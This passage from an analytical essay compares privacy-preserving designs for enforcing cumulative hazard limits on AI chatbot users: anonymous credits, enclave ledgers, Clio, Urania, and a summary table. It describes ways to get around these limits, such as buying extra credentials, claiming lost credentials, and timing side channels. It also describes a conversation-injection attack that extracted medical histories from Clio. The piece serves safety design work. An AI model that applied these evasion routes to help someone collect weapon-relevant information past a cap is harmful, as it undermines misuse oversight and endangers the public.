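The service still has to read every request to set the charge, and people often reveal who they are in what they write. A chat model also processes the earlier part of a conversation again with each new message, so the service can always link requests within one chat, and credits can hide only the links between chats.

Schlesinger and Katz warn that network addresses and timing can still link requests to one another. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face added that the length of each answer and the time the model takes to start it can also link requests. He also cited a flaw, since fixed, in vLLM, a program for running language models. Because of the flaw, differences in response time showed almost perfectly whether two requests began with the same eight tokens.

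A hidden balance also has the weaknesses of any plain sum. It counts a repeated query again, and it doesn't keep separate totals for separate harmful tasks unless the designers add more counters.

Someone also has to make sure each person gets only one credential. Mozilla suggests tying credentials to something scarce, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an email address. That works against spammers, who need thousands of identities. But a person with four email addresses would get four credentials, which defeats a hazard budget just as four accounts do. A hazard budget needs a stricter check, perhaps of a passport. People might accept this more readily than usual, since the issuer couldn't connect the passport to any question.

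Issuing one credential per person creates a problem when somebody loses their phone. If the issuer replaces lost credentials with ones that have a full allowance, an attacker can claim to have lost theirs three times and get all ten pieces. If it doesn't, an honest user loses access to every answer that counts against the limit.

Credentials are also easy to sell. Schlesinger and Katz mention that spending zero is useful for transferring a credential, because it produces a new one that nobody can link to the old. Most people will never need their hazard budget and might sell it cheaply. An attacker who has one credential needs only three more to get ten pieces.

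The biggest drawback is that nobody can investigate past use. Suppose a reviewer discovers that an answer recorded under an anonymous credential's number gave someone the last information needed to build a weapon. The number doesn't identify the user, who by then has moved on to another credential. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft on anonymous access for automated programs, acknowledges that its design supports neither lists of blocked clients nor audits of what a client has done. A court couldn't obtain anyone's history either, which protects the privacy of a pharmacist with legitimate questions but also shields a poisoner from investigation.

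Users can appeal, but they would have to start the appeal themselves, show the disputed answer and prove that they spent credit on it, perhaps with a signed receipt. The service could then issue new credit. The user gives up anonymity for that one answer, which seems reasonable if the refusal is blocking their work, but many would probably rather lose the credit if the question was embarrassing.

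### A ledger in protected hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip. It encrypts its memory so that even the company that runs the machine can't read it, and it can issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running. The user's device can check this statement before sending any data.

A service could keep a complete ledger inside an enclave. The user's device encrypts each request so that only the enclave can read it. Inside the enclave, the model answers the request, and a second program works out which pieces the answer supplied and updates the user's capability list. The company stores the list, but only the enclave can decrypt it. The company still learns which account is active, when, and roughly how much it sends, and it receives any alerts the program passes on.

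The limit works almost as well under this arrangement. Unlike a hidden balance, the ledger can skip repeats, keep a separate total for each task and recalculate old charges with a better classifier. If its rules allow, the program can also support investigations, for example by releasing a user's charged answers to a reviewer when that user reaches the cap, while keeping everyone else's sealed. If the company later changes the rule, the signed statement also changes, so outsiders can notice.

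All this depends on the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from earlier enclaves, and a single break could expose everybody's ledger. An employee with access to the storage could also cheat the limit without breaking the encryption, simply by replacing a user's current file with last month's copy, which still has budget left. The enclave needs a counter that nobody can turn back to detect old files.

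Existing private AI services aren't quite suited to enforcing cumulative limits. When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it said the system would keep no user data after sending its answer. That is excellent for privacy, but a cumulative limit requires some history. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is closer in purpose, but it checks for suspicious behaviour and doesn't keep a balance. Nobody seems to have built a hazard ledger in an enclave yet, although the necessary parts exist.

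### Patterns without individuals

Providers can also learn from conversations without keeping a record of any individual user. Anthropic's system for this is *Clio* (2024). A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, and a second model writes a short description of each group. Clio also drops groups with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50, and has another model check the descriptions for private information (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, *CLIOPATRA*, 2026).

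Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio's insights never analyse the behaviour of a specific individual or customer. Clio therefore can't enforce a cumulative limit on each user. It might show that 200 people asked about a certain chemical, but not that one of them has nine of the ten pieces of information needed to make a weapon. If only one person is working on an unusual weapon, the group may be too small to appear in Clio's results.

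It could still help a service set a sensible cap by estimating from real traffic how often people request each piece of information for honest reasons. If nearly everyone who wants a piece is a nursing student, counting it toward the cap will hurt far more honest people than attackers.

Clio's protections depend on language models removing private details, and on the assumption that a leak would have to get past every layer of protection at once. Annamalai and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail by adding their own conversations to a local copy of the system. When they knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and almost all of their answers were correct. The medical chats were synthetic, and the share of histories they could extract fell as the number of conversations grew.

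The finding matters more now that Anthropic is opening the system to outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which outside teams used the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study Claude usage. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists the teams as research groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit, in which the testers couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider an attacker who both adds conversations and reads the published results. The attack is probably much harder on the real service, where the attacker might have to add millions of conversations.

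Google researchers built a version with a mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy, adding noise when it groups the conversations, counts each group and chooses its most common keywords. A language model then writes the description from the keywords alone, so it can't copy a private detail from someone's chat. The total privacy loss is the sum of the epsilons for the three steps. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack on Clio, so he isn't a neutral judge between the two, but Urania's guarantee rests on a proof.

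The guarantee covers a single conversation, so it is weaker for a person who has many. If the total epsilon is 0.1 for each conversation, it is 7.5 for a user with 75 conversations. That user's history could then make a result about 1,800 times as likely, which is very weak protection.

Differential privacy conflicts with a per-user limit because it ensures that one person's data hardly changes the result, while a limit has to change the result for anyone who reaches the cap. If a service set the cap at three pieces and kept a noisy count for each user at ε = 1, with an average error of 1, half of those who had received exactly three pieces would appear to be below the cap, and about 2.5% of those who had received none would appear to have reached it.

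These methods are already in use. Anthropic runs its system on millions of conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), Google applied Urania to real prompts about making and editing images. Newer versions keep appearing, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict differential privacy guarantees.

### The designs compared

The last column of this table covers theft, court orders and snooping by employees. Every "yes" in the first column assumes that one person can't get several accounts or credentials.

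| Design | Enforces a total | Allows appeal | Allows investigation | Resists disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hashes of requests | no, they match only exact repeats | only if the user kept the text | can confirm a guess | fairly well, while the secret number stays secret |
| Embeddings | no, but they help link requests | poorly | partly, by recovering the text | poorly |
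| Capability list | yes, and ignores repeats | only if someone kept the text | shows which pieces, but not why | partly, since it still names the topics |
| Bare count | yes, but counts repeats | only if someone kept the text | hardly | better than a list |
| Anonymous credits | yes, but counts repeats | only if the user reveals the answer | no | very well for who asked, but not for any text the service keeps |
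| Ledger in an enclave | yes | yes, if the program allows it | only what the program releases | well, until someone breaks the hardware |
| Clio | no | no balance to dispute | group patterns only | fairly well, with no formal guarantee |
| Urania | no | no balance to dispute | group patterns only | very well for one conversation, less so for a whole history |
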